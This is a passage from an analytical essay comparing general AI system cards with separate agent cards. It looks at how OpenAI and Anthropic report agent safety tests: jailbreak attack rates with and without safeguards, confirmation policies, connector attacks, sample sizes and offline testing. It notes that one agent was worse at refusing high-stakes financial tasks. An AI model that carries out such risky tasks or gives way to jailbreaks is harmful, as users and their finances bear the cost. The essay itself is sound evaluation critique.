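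Separate cards can also reveal declines. OpenAI tested both ChatGPT agent and the o3 Operator, and the ChatGPT agent card showed that the new agent was worse at refusing high-stakes financial tasks. The main advantage of general cards is that OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with nearly every major model, so tests in the standard set get repeated. A new browser or a weaker approval rule doesn't prompt a new card as reliably.

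Repeated scores are less useful without the number of test cases, because readers may not know whether a change in a score reflects a change in the agent. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes several declines on content and image tests as not statistically significant, but gives no sample sizes for its tests of confirmations or connectors. In the Astra card, OpenAI includes 95% confidence intervals for fixed jailbreak attacks but none for the workplace tasks.

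General cards can cover the harness. Anthropic published attack rates with and without safeguards in several of its general cards, and OpenAI tested Astra with and without its confirmation policy. For GPT-5, outside testers attacked the connectors and their protections together. The usual objection to general cards, that they leave out the harness, is still partly right. OpenAI explains that, unless noted, the results in its system cards come from evaluations in "an offline setting", and it ran many of Astra's alignment tests without the safeguards that customers would have.

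The dots appendix comes closest to combining the two forms, but it could still go out of date as quickly as Operator's card did. OpenAI released a newer Astra seven weeks later.
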